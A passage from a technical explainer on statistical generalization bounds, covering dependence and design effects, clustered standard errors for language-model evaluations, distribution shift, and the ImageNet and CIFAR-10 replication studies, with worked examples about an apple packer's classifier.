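(Several other rows of the published table seem to be out of order, because the claimed bound minus the training error should be the same for every network.)

The vision transformer in the last row has the largest gap between training and test error of the 30 networks, 16.9 points, so any larger slack would have put all 30 claimed bounds above the test errors. The slack is the same for every network, so the order of the claimed bounds depends only on training error. The vision transformer has the lowest claimed bound, although 18 of the other 29 networks have a lower test error.

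An ordinary test-set bound would be far more useful here. For the same vision transformer, the exact binomial bound from the 50,000 validation images is 20.6% at δ = 0.05, provided nobody used those images to choose the network or its settings.

Than and Phan also report that one component of their theory has a correlation of 0.986 with test error across six networks. But they calculated this component from the networks' errors on the same validation images used to measure test error, so a high correlation was to be expected. Their bounds are much looser on smaller datasets and become vacuous below roughly ten thousand examples, where Than and Phan acknowledge that older bounds may be tighter.

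The certified bounds that Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker published in October 2026 rest on a sounder argument, but their tasks are much smaller. Apart from synthetic data, they trained small networks on 500 examples each to make two-way distinctions:

- odd and even digits in MNIST
- animals and vehicles in ten ImageNet classes, using features from a ResNet-18 network that they left unchanged
- hateful and other tweets, using the internal representations of the language models Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.2.

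The tweet experiment used another 500 examples for validation and 500 for testing. In the plots, the certified bounds stay above the measured gaps and are orders of magnitude tighter than other bounds with a complete proof.

These results cannot be compared with the error rates above because they bound an average gap in loss, not the error of a single model. Finding one model whose gap is below the bound is therefore only weak evidence for the theorem.

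### Minimax risk classifiers

Minimax risk classifiers have the tightest published bounds. Their upper bound is the highest error over a set of plausible distributions. In 2020, Mazuelas and colleagues reported upper and lower bounds for six UCI datasets, computed by training once on all the examples. They measured test error with ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into ten parts with the same mix of categories and testing on each part a classifier trained on the other nine. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over the ten parts.

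| Dataset | Lower bound (%) | Test error (%) | Upper bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammographic | 16 | 18 ± 4 | 21 |
| Haberman | 24 | 27 ± 3 | 27 |
| Indian liver | 28 | 29 ± 1 | 30 |
| Diabetes | 22 | 26 ± 3 | 28 |
| Credit | 12 | 15 ± 18 | 17 |
| Glass | 22 | 36 ± 8 | 47 |

No average test error exceeds its upper bound, though on Haberman the two are equal after rounding. On five of the six datasets the upper bound is within three points of the error. Kääriäinen and Langford's test-set bound for diabetes was almost 18 points above the error.

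Much of this tightness again comes from using small allowances for error in the feature averages. Mazuelas and colleagues set them to 0.25/√n here, but the theorem in the same paper requires about 2.1/√n for about 200 features and δ = 0.05. The upper bounds in the table are therefore unproved estimates.

On the Credit dataset, the average error of 15% was below the bound of 17%, but at least one of the ten parts of the data must have had an error above the bound. The standard deviation across the parts was 18 points, and it could not have been more than about 7 if every part had an error of 17% or less, even allowing for rounding.

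This spread probably arose because the parts themselves differed. Each part contains about 69 credit applicants, and with independent examples the errors on such parts would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, so chance is not a good explanation. The minimax classifier was not the cause, because an SVM and a random forest had spreads of 17 and 15 points on the same data. The parts could differ if the file listed the applicants in some meaningful order and the division followed it, but Mazuelas and colleagues do not discuss the spread or mention shuffling.

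Mazuelas and colleagues ran a larger comparison on ten UCI datasets in their 2022 paper. They split each dataset at random 20 times, with 20% of the examples for testing, and trained classifiers with 20 settings of a scale parameter on each split. The minimax upper bound differed from the test error by around 5 points. The difference was around 10 points for the deterministic version of the classifier, which always picks the category with the highest score. PAC-Bayes bounds for SVMs were much looser than either.

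The same comparison included a method that uses the set of all distributions within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the training data. Mazuelas and colleagues found its bounds much less reliable than their own when they used one distance for all datasets. If the distance is too small for a dataset, the set leaves out the true distribution, and the error can exceed the bound even when the data are i.i.d. The error of a minimax risk classifier can also exceed its bound if its set of distributions leaves out the true one.

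Another experiment in the 2022 paper avoids the problem of unknown true error. Mazuelas and colleagues treated two large datasets, with 48,842 and 17,898 examples, as entire populations and repeatedly drew 1,000 random training examples from each. Because they knew the population, they could calculate the exact error in every feature average. The minimax risk was close to the classifier's error for most choices of the allowance. Adding the slack needed for a 95% guarantee gave higher bounds that were still informative. Random sampling also ensures that the training examples represent the known population, but nobody can ensure that training examples represent data collected in the future.

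### How slack hides a rise in error

A loose bound can stay above the true error even when the i.i.d. assumption fails badly, but a small violation is enough to push the true error above a tight bound. Two cases modelled on the first table show how large this difference is.

Suppose a classifier for heart disease errs on 20% of patients at one hospital and 30% at another. Someone computes an exact bound on its error rate at δ = 0.01 from a random sample of 24 patients at the first hospital. The bound is above 30% in about 97% of such samples. In those cases it also holds for the second hospital, although its proof does not cover the patients there.

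Suppose a forest classifier errs on 5.7% of the examples in one region and on 6.2% in another. A bound computed from 52,000 examples in the first region adds about 0.25 percentage points to the error measured on them. In about 99% of random draws of those examples, the bound is below 6.2%, so it does not hold for the second region. It fails this often even though the rise in error is only a twentieth of the rise in the hospital case.

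A larger test set shrinks the slack, which is the gap between the bound and the measured error, but it doesn't change the rise in error. At a measured error of 5% and δ = 0.01, the slack of the exact bound falls to one percentage point at about 3,000 test examples. With more examples than that, a one-point rise in error makes the bound more likely to fail than to hold.

A sharper formula lowers the bound, as more data does. For the fruit packer's 1,000-bit classifier and the same 40,000 photographs, the Occam bound was 12.3% in its square-root form and 7.3% in its sharper form. If the classifier erred on 9% of next month's apples, only the square-root bound would still hold. Both bounds are valid for i.i.d. photographs. The square-root bound is higher only because it approximates the binomial distribution more crudely, not because it accounts for changes in apples or cameras from month to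 month.

The heart and vote results provide little evidence about whether the i.i.d. assumption held, because the bounds would have exceeded the test error even if that error had been ten points higher. The covtype and mnist bounds would have fallen below the test error if it had been half a point higher, but Kääriäinen and Langford split the data at random, which made even that small a rise unlikely.

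## What happens to a bound when the examples are not independent?

Suppose the packer's 10,000 test photographs show apples from 200 crates, 50 from each, and the packer picked the crates at random from all those the suppliers deliver. Future apples will arrive in new crates from the same suppliers, so the distribution does not change. But apples in one crate grew in the same orchard and travelled together, so a classifier that errs on one is more likely to err on the others. The photographs are therefore identically distributed but not independent. The true error is the probability that the classifier errs on an apple from a newly drawn crate.

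### A fixed classifier

If the packer fixed the classifier beforehand, its measured error is still correct on average. Each photograph on its own leads to a mistake with probability p, and the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. Seldin gives this argument for i.i.d. examples, but no step requires independence.

Dependence does change how far the measured error strays from p. Let v = p(1 − p) be the variance of a single outcome (1 for a mistake, 0 otherwise), and let r be the correlation between the outcomes for two apples from the same crate. If r is 0, a mistake on one apple makes a mistake on another no more likely. If r is 1, the classifier gets each crate entirely right or entirely wrong. For n examples in independent groups of size g, the variance of the measured error follows in three steps:

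1. The variance of the number of mistakes in one group is the sum of g variances, each equal to v, and g(g − 1) covariances, each equal to rv. The total is gv(1 + (g − 1)r).
2. The n/g groups are independent, so their variances add up to nv(1 + (g − 1)r).
3. Dividing the number of mistakes by n divides its variance by n², which leaves (v/n)(1 + (g − 1)r).

With independent examples the variance would be v/n, so dependence multiplies it by 1 + (g − 1)r. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) credits it to a 1965 textbook by Leslie Kish. Dividing n by the factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would give an equally precise average.

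The table shows how the results for the packer's 200 crates depend on r. The slack comes from Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05, with the effective sample size in place of n. The last column gives the share of draws in which the packer's usual bound, with its slack of 1.2 points, falls below a true error of 8%.

| Correlation r | Variance factor | Effective size | Slack (points) | Usual bound fails |
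|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1.2 | 2 in a million |
| 0.02 | 1.98 | 5,051 | 1.7 | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 1,695 | 3.0 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 392 | 6.2 | 19% |
| 1 | 50 | 200 | 8.7 | 26% |

The last row is an exact calculation. The usual bound is below 8% when the measured error is below about 6.8%, meaning the classifier got at most 13 of the 200 crates wrong. If the true error is 8%, the binomial probability of this is 26.4%. If all 10,000 photographs were independent, the bound would fall below 8% only if the classifier made at most 677 mistakes, when 800 are expected.

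The failure rates for the rows in between use a normal approximation. The slacks in those rows are only rules of thumb, because the right variance alone is not enough for Hoeffding's proof. A slack of 8.7 points is safe for any r, because the 200 crate averages are independent and lie between 0 and 1.

Hoeffding's formula is loose enough at low error rates to remain valid under some dependence. At a true error of 8%, its failure rate exceeds the nominal 5% only when r is above about 0.13. The exact binomial bound has almost no slack, so it fails in about 12% of draws at r = 0.02 and in 46% at r = 1.

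A correlation of 0.02 is easy to reach. If the classifier errs on 4% of the apples in half the crates and on 12% in the other half, r is 0.022. An r of about 0.5 requires much larger differences between crates, such as an error rate of about 75% in one crate out of twelve and 2% in the rest.

Photographing more apples from the same crates helps less and less. As g grows, the effective size approaches the number of crates divided by r, so at r = 0.5, photographs from the 200 crates are never equivalent to more than 400 independent ones. If every photograph comes from a single crate, adding photographs makes the measured error converge to that crate's error rate, which may be far from the true error. The earlier example of one photograph saved 10,000 times is the extreme case. The measured error would be either 0% or 100%, so if the true error were 50%, it would be 50 points off regardless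 of the number of copies.

### A trained classifier

Training makes the problem worse, because a classifier can learn to recognize the sources. Suppose apples bruise only when somebody drops a crate, so the apples in each crate are either all bruised or all sound, with equal probability. Each crate has one of a million serial numbers, visible in the photographs. The packer's 40,000 training photographs come from 800 crates.

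A classifier can now store the serial numbers of the 400 or so bruised crates and answer "sound" for any other number. It makes no mistakes on the training photographs. On new crates it almost always answers "sound", so its true error is about 50%.

A serial number takes up about 20 bits, so the list takes about 8,000. With a training error of zero, the sharper form of the Occam bound is

true error ≤ 1 − e^(−(8,000 × ln 2 + ln 20)/40,000) ≈ 13%.

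The bound is 37 points too low, and an unlucky draw doesn't explain the error, since nearly every set of 800 crates would give the same result. The Occam bound is meant to guard against this kind of memorization, and it would if the photographs were independent. If the 40,000 photographs came from 40,000 different crates, the classifier would have to store about 20,000 serial numbers, and the bound would be 99.9%. With 50 photographs per crate, storing one serial number lets the classifier label 50 photographs correctly. The length of the list grows with the number of crates, but the formula divides it by the number of photographs. Dividing by the 800 crates instead raises the bound to 99.9%, which is valid, though vacuous.

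*Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (2025) gives a general result of this kind for regression, where a model predicts numbers instead of categories. It proves that a model chosen for its low training error approaches the best possible one at the usual i.i.d. rate, with the effective sample size in place of n.

Medical data often resemble the crates, because all recordings of one patient share a diagnosis. To expose the problem, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, shuffled the diagnoses among the participants in a study, so that each person's recordings still had a single label but the label was unrelated to the disease. Classifiers could still predict the shuffled labels accurately for other recordings of the same people, which was possible only by recognizing the individuals. In synthetic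 data, this happened even when a person's recordings were independent of one another, as long as people differed in the typical level or spread of their measurements.

A classifier that recognizes the source of an example does no harm by it if future examples come from the same sources. For example, a program that monitors one known patient can use that patient's peculiarities. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (*Model validation in machine learning*, 2026) therefore advise first deciding what will be new when the classifier is used, such as a recording, a patient or a hospital, and treating that as the independent unit.

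### Forms of dependence

Baygin and colleagues mention three kinds of repeated measurements of one subject: short segments of brain recordings (EEG), scans of a patient's two eyes, and repeated blood tests. They count 600 EEG segments from 30 people as 30 independent units for any claim about new people. If the correlation within each person were 0.6, the variance formula would give an effective size of 48. Counting people is cautious because, when each person contributes the same number of segments, the effective size cannot be lower than 30, even if the correlation is 1.

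Asking a language model to judge one item repeatedly creates the same kind of dependence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that treating ten judgments of an item as independent typically understates the standard error by a factor of 2.7. For the model with the most correlated judgments, ten judgments were equivalent to 1.116 independent ones, and twenty were equivalent to 1.123.

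Examples close together in time often resemble each other, but the resemblance fades with distance. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) describes the standard approach, which adds up the correlations over all distances. If the correlation between outcomes k steps apart is φ^k, the variance of a long series' average is (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times what it would be for independent examples. At φ = 0.9 this factor is 19, so 10,000 successive examples carry about as much information as 526 independent ones. Exponential fading is typical of Markov chains, where the next state depends only on the current one. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses it to calculate effective sample sizes.

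Nearby pixels in a satellite image can be correlated. In *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?*, Young (2026) considers a square image with n pixels per side and correlation over a range of ℓ pixels. The effective sample size is about n²/ℓ² instead of n², ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

Young also proves that no learning algorithm can avoid this loss in general. The proof divides the image into squares of ℓ × ℓ identical pixels, so a whole square gives no more information than one of its pixels. An image with 10,000 pixels per side has 100 million pixels, but if the range is 20 to 50 pixels, its effective size is only 40,000 to 250,000.

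The range often varies within an image. If half of it is cropland with a range of 40 pixels and half is forest with a range of 5, the effective size is about n²/812. Using a single average range of 22 gives n²/484, which is too high by a factor of 1.7.

Young also estimated effective sizes for real images by resampling blocks of pixels. In an image of Iowa with a range of 5.6 pixels, 149,865 test pixels were equivalent to about 11,900 independent ones. In an image of Chesapeake Bay with a range of 101 pixels, 112,497 test pixels were equivalent to 171. Dividing the number of test pixels by ℓ² would give about 4,800 and 11, so the formula indicates how the effective size changes with the range but doesn't estimate it precisely.

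In a simulation, Young trained decision trees on a random half of the pixels in an image and tested them on the other half and on newly generated images. As the range of spatial correlation between pixels grew, the error on the other half fell while the error on new images rose. At a range of 70 pixels, the error on new images was 2.8 percentage points higher. The trees had memorized local patterns that continued into the neighbouring test pixels. Young notes that a linear classifier would show hardly any gap on these data, because it is too simple to memorize such patterns.

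Data collected from the internet contain many near-duplicates. If a dataset has three copies of everything, a fixed classifier's measured error is only as precise as it would be with a third of the examples. The problem can be much worse for a trained classifier. Hutter (2022), in *Testing Independence of Exchangeable Random Variables*, calculates that if someone sets aside a random tenth of such a dataset for testing, 99% of the test items also have a copy in the training data. A classifier that only memorizes its training data would then score almost perfectly on the test but fail on new data.

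Shuffling the data does not remove copies. Removing exact copies can still leave near-copies, such as a cropped or compressed version of the same picture, or a document that quotes another at length. Hutter argues that there is no clear threshold for when two such items count as duplicates.

Examples may be dependent because they come from a common source. Several questions may be about the same text, or a program may generate many problems from one template by changing names and numbers. The examples differ, but a classifier that misunderstands the text or the template is likely to get several of them wrong. Tests of language models often contain such examples.

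### Clustered standard errors for language models

An evaluation of a language model usually reports the share of questions answered correctly, sometimes with a standard error that assumes independent questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors instead, a technique from the social sciences. For n questions with scores sᵢ and an average score s̄,

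(clustered standard error)² = (ordinary standard error)² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions from the same source. If related questions tend to be answered correctly or incorrectly together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. The formula does not require groups of equal size or a known value of r.

Miller applied it to Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has each math problem in ten languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

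| Test | Questions | Sources | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Implied effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its average score is much less precise. The methods are old, and the software library *evalci* (2026) now implements them for model evaluations.

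Grouping does not always matter. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that clustering by prompt barely changed the standard errors for Arena, a collection of human comparisons between models, because few prompts occur more than once. *JudgeSense* (2026), which studies how prompt wording affects language models used as judges, drew its test items from a smaller number of documents and questions, but clustering by these sources changed none of its conclusions.

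Qiu measured what happens when a test of fixed length draws on fewer sources. A small language model answered 100 mathematics problems at a time from GSM-Symbolic, which generates problems from templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74. Ordinary 95% intervals stayed about equally wide, but they covered the score on the full pool of problems less and less often:

| Selection of 100 problems | Standard deviation of score (points) | Coverage of 95% intervals |
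|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.2 | 51% |

(The first row exceeds 95% because 100 templates are a large share of the 250 available, which makes the score more stable than the ordinary formula assumes.)

The correlation was much lower on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. Its median over 129 AI systems was 0.034, and it varied between systems because it depends on each system's mistakes as well as on the tasks. Even with this low correlation, the coverage of 95% intervals fell to 83% when all 40 tasks in a test came from one project.

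Clustering by the wrong groups can also mislead. Qiu grouped the problems of MATH-500, a mathematics test, by subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals covered the score 58% of the time when each sample contained only some of the groups, and 99% of the time when every sample had the same mix of groups. The low coverage came from the changing mix, and there was no evidence that the problems shared sources.

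In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For four of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the ranking, the test was too small to reliably detect a gap of the observed size. Accounting for clustering by subject raised this to six pairs. The higher count is appropriate if the ranking is meant to hold for other subjects too. If only these 14 subjects matter, in fixed proportions, the choice of subjects adds no uncertainty.

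Clustered errors also need enough sources. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole sources from the current test. Its intervals covered the score 85% of the time with ten templates on GSM-Symbolic, but never with a single project on SWE-bench, because one project gives no information about how much projects differ. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from other questions or from earlier systems' results, and widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for the share of correct answers. For the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, coverage still reached only 76% with ten templates.

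## What happens to a bound when the test data come from a different distribution?

The crates in the last example made the photographs dependent but left their distribution unchanged. Now suppose the photographs are independent, but next month's apples differ from those in the test set. A bound computed from the old photographs still limits the true error on the old distribution, but the packer needs the true error on the new one.

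### Three kinds of shift

An example consists of an input and a label, so a shift can change the inputs, the labels or the relation between them.

Covariate shift changes how often different inputs appear but not how labels depend on inputs. For example, the packer might start buying russets, which have rough brown skin and were not in the training data. Many of the photographs would then look different, but what counts as a bruise would stay the same.

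Label shift changes the proportions of the classes but not the distribution of examples within each class. Suppose a classifier errs on 23% of bruised apples and 3% of sound ones, and 10% of apples are bruised. Its true error is 0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 3% = 5%. If rough roads raise the share of bruised apples to 30%, the true error rises to 9%, even though the error rate on each class stays the same.

Concept shift changes the correct label for the same input. For example, a supermarket might start rejecting apples with small marks that it used to accept. If 4% of apples have such marks and the classifier labels them all sound, which used to be correct, its true error rises from 5% to 9% on the same photographs. Either this change or the rough roads would explain the 9% test error that the packer found the following month, and the packer cannot tell which from the error rate alone.

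Names for these shifts vary. For example, *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also calls covariate shift "feature shift". Real shifts often combine more than one type. A hailstorm would bruise more apples and leave marks that look different from those of rough handling.

### The total variation inequality

Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q that of the test data. Their total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of labelled examples. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no examples in common.

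One such set contains all the examples that the classifier gets wrong. Its probability under P is the old true error, and its probability under Q is the new true error. These two probabilities cannot differ by more than the largest difference over all sets, so

new true error ≤ old true error + TV(P, Q).

An i.i.d. bound limits the old true error. Combining the two gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

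new true error ≤ measured error + slack + TV(P, Q).

The i.i.d. bound includes the slack but no term for the shift, and we cannot calculate TV(P, Q) from the old data. Bounds that include a shift term, covered in a later section, need new data or further assumptions.

Under the supermarket's new rule, the error rises by 4 points, the most that the 4-point distance between the distributions allows. The rough roads move the distributions 20 points apart, but the error again rises by only 4 points because the classifier gets most bruised apples right.

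The distance can also be large when nothing relevant has changed. If a new camera prints the date in the corner of every photograph, TV(P, Q) is 1, since dated photographs had probability 0 before and have probability 1 now. A classifier that ignores the corner has the same true error as before. The inequality gives the worst case over all classifiers, so a large distance doesn't mean that a particular bound has failed.

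### How looseness covers a shift

Suppose that 10% of next month's apples are russets and that the classifier mislabels 40% of them. It still mislabels 5% of the rest. The new true error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. The total variation distance is 10 points, so the inequality allows an error of up to 15%.

The table shows the bounds the packer would get from different numbers of old photographs, with δ = 0.05 and a measured error of exactly 5%. In practice the measured error varies from draw to draw, and the last column allows for this.

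| Old photographs | Slack (points) | Hoeffding bound (%) | Exact binomial bound (%) | Draws in which the Hoeffding bound is below 8.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 | 17.2 | 10.2 | none |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 8.9 | 6.3 | 31% |
| 2,000 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 5.4 | practically all |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 | practically all |

With 1,000 photographs, the Hoeffding bound of 8.9% still holds for the new apples, but only because it is loose. The russets raise the error by 3.5 points, leaving only 0.4 of the bound's 3.9 points of slack. That leaves little room for sampling error, so the bound fails in 31% of draws instead of at most 5%. The exact bound has less slack and is already too low at this sample size.

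With more than about 1,200 photographs, a measured error of 5% gives a Hoeffding bound below 8.5%. At 10,000 photographs the bound is 6.2%, and it is practically certain to fail. A stricter confidence level hardly helps. The packer would have to set δ to about two in a hundred billion to raise the slack at 10,000 photographs to 3.5 points.

A random sample of next month's apples would solve the problem, because about a tenth of it would be russets and the ordinary bound would apply.

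A shift can also lower the error. In the example, the error changes by the share of new apples times the difference between the error rates on new and old ones, which is 0.1 × (40% − 5%) = 3.5 points. If the new variety were easier to judge than the old ones, the error would fall. If smoother roads cut the share of bruised apples from 10% to 5%, the true error would fall from 5% to 4%. The i.i.d. assumption would be false in both cases, but the bound would be less likely to fall below the test error than it was before the shift.

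### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured how much error rises on new data when people try to keep the distribution the same. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they built new test sets for two of the most widely used image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and 10,000 of the pictures form its test set. Its makers had taken them from a larger collection sorted by keyword, and many suitable pictures were left over. Recht and colleagues collected the new set in four steps:

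1. They found the keyword of every CIFAR-10 picture and listed the 25 most common keywords for each class.
2. One researcher took the role of the student labellers who had worked on the original, and picked about 9,000 candidates under those keywords. Another took the role of the original researchers and removed unclear pictures.
3. They drew about 2,000 pictures so that each keyword had the same share as in the original. (The most common keyword for airplanes was "stealth bomber", so an arbitrary choice of airplanes would have looked quite different.)
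4. They removed near-duplicates of one another and of pictures in CIFAR-10.

For ImageNet, the researchers searched Flickr, which the original makers had used, for pictures uploaded in a similar period. At least ten paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged whether each candidate showed the class in question. The share who said yes is the picture's selection frequency. The workers also judged some of the original pictures, and the researchers then chose ten new pictures per class, 10,000 in all, with a spread of selection frequencies similar to that of the originals.

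Finally, they tested existing classifiers on the new pictures. The bound in the table is the upper end of the exact 95% interval for the error on the original test data, so it is a test-set bound at δ = 0.025.

| Classifier | Dataset | Original test error (%) | Bound (%) | New test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | CIFAR-10 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
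| VGG-15 | CIFAR-10 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 15.1 |
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 14.4 | 15.1 | 26.9 |
| PNASNet Large | ImageNet | 17.1 | 17.5 | 27.8 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 21.7 | 22.1 | 33.0 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 43.5 | 43.9 | 56.0 |

Every new error is far above the bound. On ImageNet the slack is 0.4 points, and the error rose by more than 25 times that amount. Across all the classifiers tested, error rose by about 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The original ImageNet test set contained 50,000 pictures, but a Hoeffding bound at δ = 0.05 would have covered an 11-point rise only if the set had contained no more than about 120.

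### Was it the shift?

Researchers had been tuning classifiers on these two test sets for years, so the low original errors could reflect selection, as with the luckiest of the packer's 1,000 coin-flipping classifiers. Recht and colleagues split the rise in error into three parts:

- the adaptivity gap, from tuning on the original test set
- the distribution gap, from differences between the old and new distributions
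- the sampling error of the new test set.

Sampling error is about one percentage point on the new test sets, so it explains little of the drop in accuracy. To judge the effect of tuning, the researchers compared older classifiers with newer ones, which had benefited from more years of tuning. If tuning had caused the drop, the newer classifiers should have lost more accuracy on the new images, but they lost less. Each point of accuracy gained on the original data corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of classifiers hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the difference in distribution was the main cause, though they acknowledged that tuning might have lowered every classifier's accuracy by about the same amount.

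They also ruled out several other explanations on CIFAR-10. About 8% of the original test images had near-duplicates in the training data, but for a network with 93% accuracy these could inflate the score by only 0.6 points. Cross-validation on the original data gave VGG-15 error rates of 6.0% to 6.5%, far below the 15.1% on the new images, because randomly splitting one dataset does not reproduce a shift between two datasets.

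A distribution shift can be almost undetectable and still double a classifier's error. The researchers trained networks to tell the old CIFAR-10 test pictures from the new ones, and the best was right only 53.1% of the time. That result is consistent with a shift that raises error by 8 points, because such a rise requires a total variation distance of only 8 points. At that distance, even the best possible detector would be right only 54% of the time when choosing between equal numbers of old and new pictures.

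ImageNet provided more direct evidence. From the same pool of candidates, the researchers assembled two further test sets with higher selection frequencies:

| New test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | +11.8 |
| At least 0.7 for each picture | 0.85 | +3.2 |
| Highest in each class | 0.93 | −2.1 |

The source, classes and workers were the same, so the 14-point change in error came from a seemingly minor difference in the rule for choosing pictures. In the last row, the shift lowered the error, so an i.i.d. bound from the original data would have held for those pictures on average, even though they came from a different distribution.

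### Later explanations of the ImageNet result

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching of selection frequencies. With only about ten workers per picture, each frequency is a noisy estimate. The Flickr pool contained many poor pictures, so when eight of ten workers selected a candidate, its true frequency was often lower. The original ImageNet pictures had already passed an earlier selection, so one with the same measured frequency was more likely to have been underestimated. Matching on measured frequency therefore paired original pictures with worse new ones.

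To measure the effect, Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture in both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, although the new ones had scored slightly higher in the first measurement. They then estimated what the accuracy would have been if the frequencies had been properly matched. Simple reweighting reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Noise in the 40 votes still affects this estimate. Accounting for that noise with a statistical model reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

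The correction also weakens the argument about tuning. With the correction, each point gained on the original data corresponds to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new data, so it is no longer clear that newer classifiers lose less accuracy than older ones. Some of the remaining 3.6 points could come from tuning.

The correction explains what the shift consisted of, but it matters little for the bound, because the classifiers' error rate was still 11.7 points higher on the new pictures. Even a rise of 3.6 points is nine times the slack of 0.4 points.

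Later work examined the pictures and labels themselves. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) found more Instagram-style photographs in the new set. All the original pictures date from before 2012, while some of the new ones are from 2012 to 2014, and the paper conjectures that this small time difference contributed to the drop.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute the drop in accuracy on the new pictures to the scoring. Many pictures show several objects, but the benchmark accepts only one label. Across 315 classifiers, accuracy dropped by 6 to 14 points with the usual scoring and by 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted as correct. In their data, about 48% of the new pictures have several valid labels, compared with about 16% of the original ones.

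That contrast is probably exaggerated, because the labels came from two different projects. In an earlier check of 1,000 pictures from each set, cited by Anzaku and colleagues, the shares were 34.4% and 30.0%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 original pictures and found several labels on 33.3% of them. If the older project missed many valid labels, some of the classifiers' correct answers on the original pictures were marked wrong, and the drop looks smaller than it should.

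Labelling mistakes also matter, but the following estimates do not establish that they caused the drop, because the original set has similar problems. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new pictures have a wrong label, based on cases where two strong models agree with each other but not with the label. They estimate that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined the pictures that all 66 tested classifiers get wrong and found that 67% of the new ones and 61% of the original ones were mislabelled.

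No study has yet divided the whole drop among these causes. Several involve how people select and label pictures, which is easy to overlook when comparing two datasets by eye. The true error also depends on this process, because it is the rate at which the classifier disagrees with the labels people assign, including the wrong ones.

### Measures that predict error under a shift

If a bound does not cover shifted data, another number computed from the training data might still indicate which classifiers will stay accurate on it. Researchers call such numbers generalization measures. Jiang and colleagues compared 40 of them in 2020 on ordinary test data. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) extended that benchmark to two altered versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, one with corruptions such as added noise and one with sequences of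 small perturbations.

They trained many versions of three kinds of convolutional network, varying settings such as the learning rate. For each network they computed measures from six families, using only the original CIFAR-10 data:

- simple baselines, such as the number of parameters
- norms of the weights, and margins between the categories
- sharpness, or how much the training loss rises when someone slightly changes the weights
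- properties of the gradients used in training
- information criteria, which penalize a model's loss for its complexity
- calibration, or how well the network's confidence matches its accuracy.

They then checked whether each measure ranked the networks in the same order as the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered pictures. Within each group of networks that differ in one setting, the score is

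(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs,

so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is useless.

Sharpness kept its predictive value best. Gradient measures, information criteria and calibration often predicted the gap on altered images better than the gap on ordinary ones. For calibration, this came mostly from one kind of network, where its score on corrupted images was 0.36, compared with 0.04 and 0.09 for the other two kinds. Baselines, norms and margins gave mixed results. How well the measures worked also depended on what differed between the networks. In one kind of network, many measures ranked networks with different learning rates no better than chance, but did much better with networks that differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

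Another test used each measure to pick one network from a group. The regret is 0 if the chosen network has the smallest gap in the group and 1 if it has the largest.

| Rule for picking a network | Average regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled by the size of the weights | 0.13 | 0.08–0.19 |
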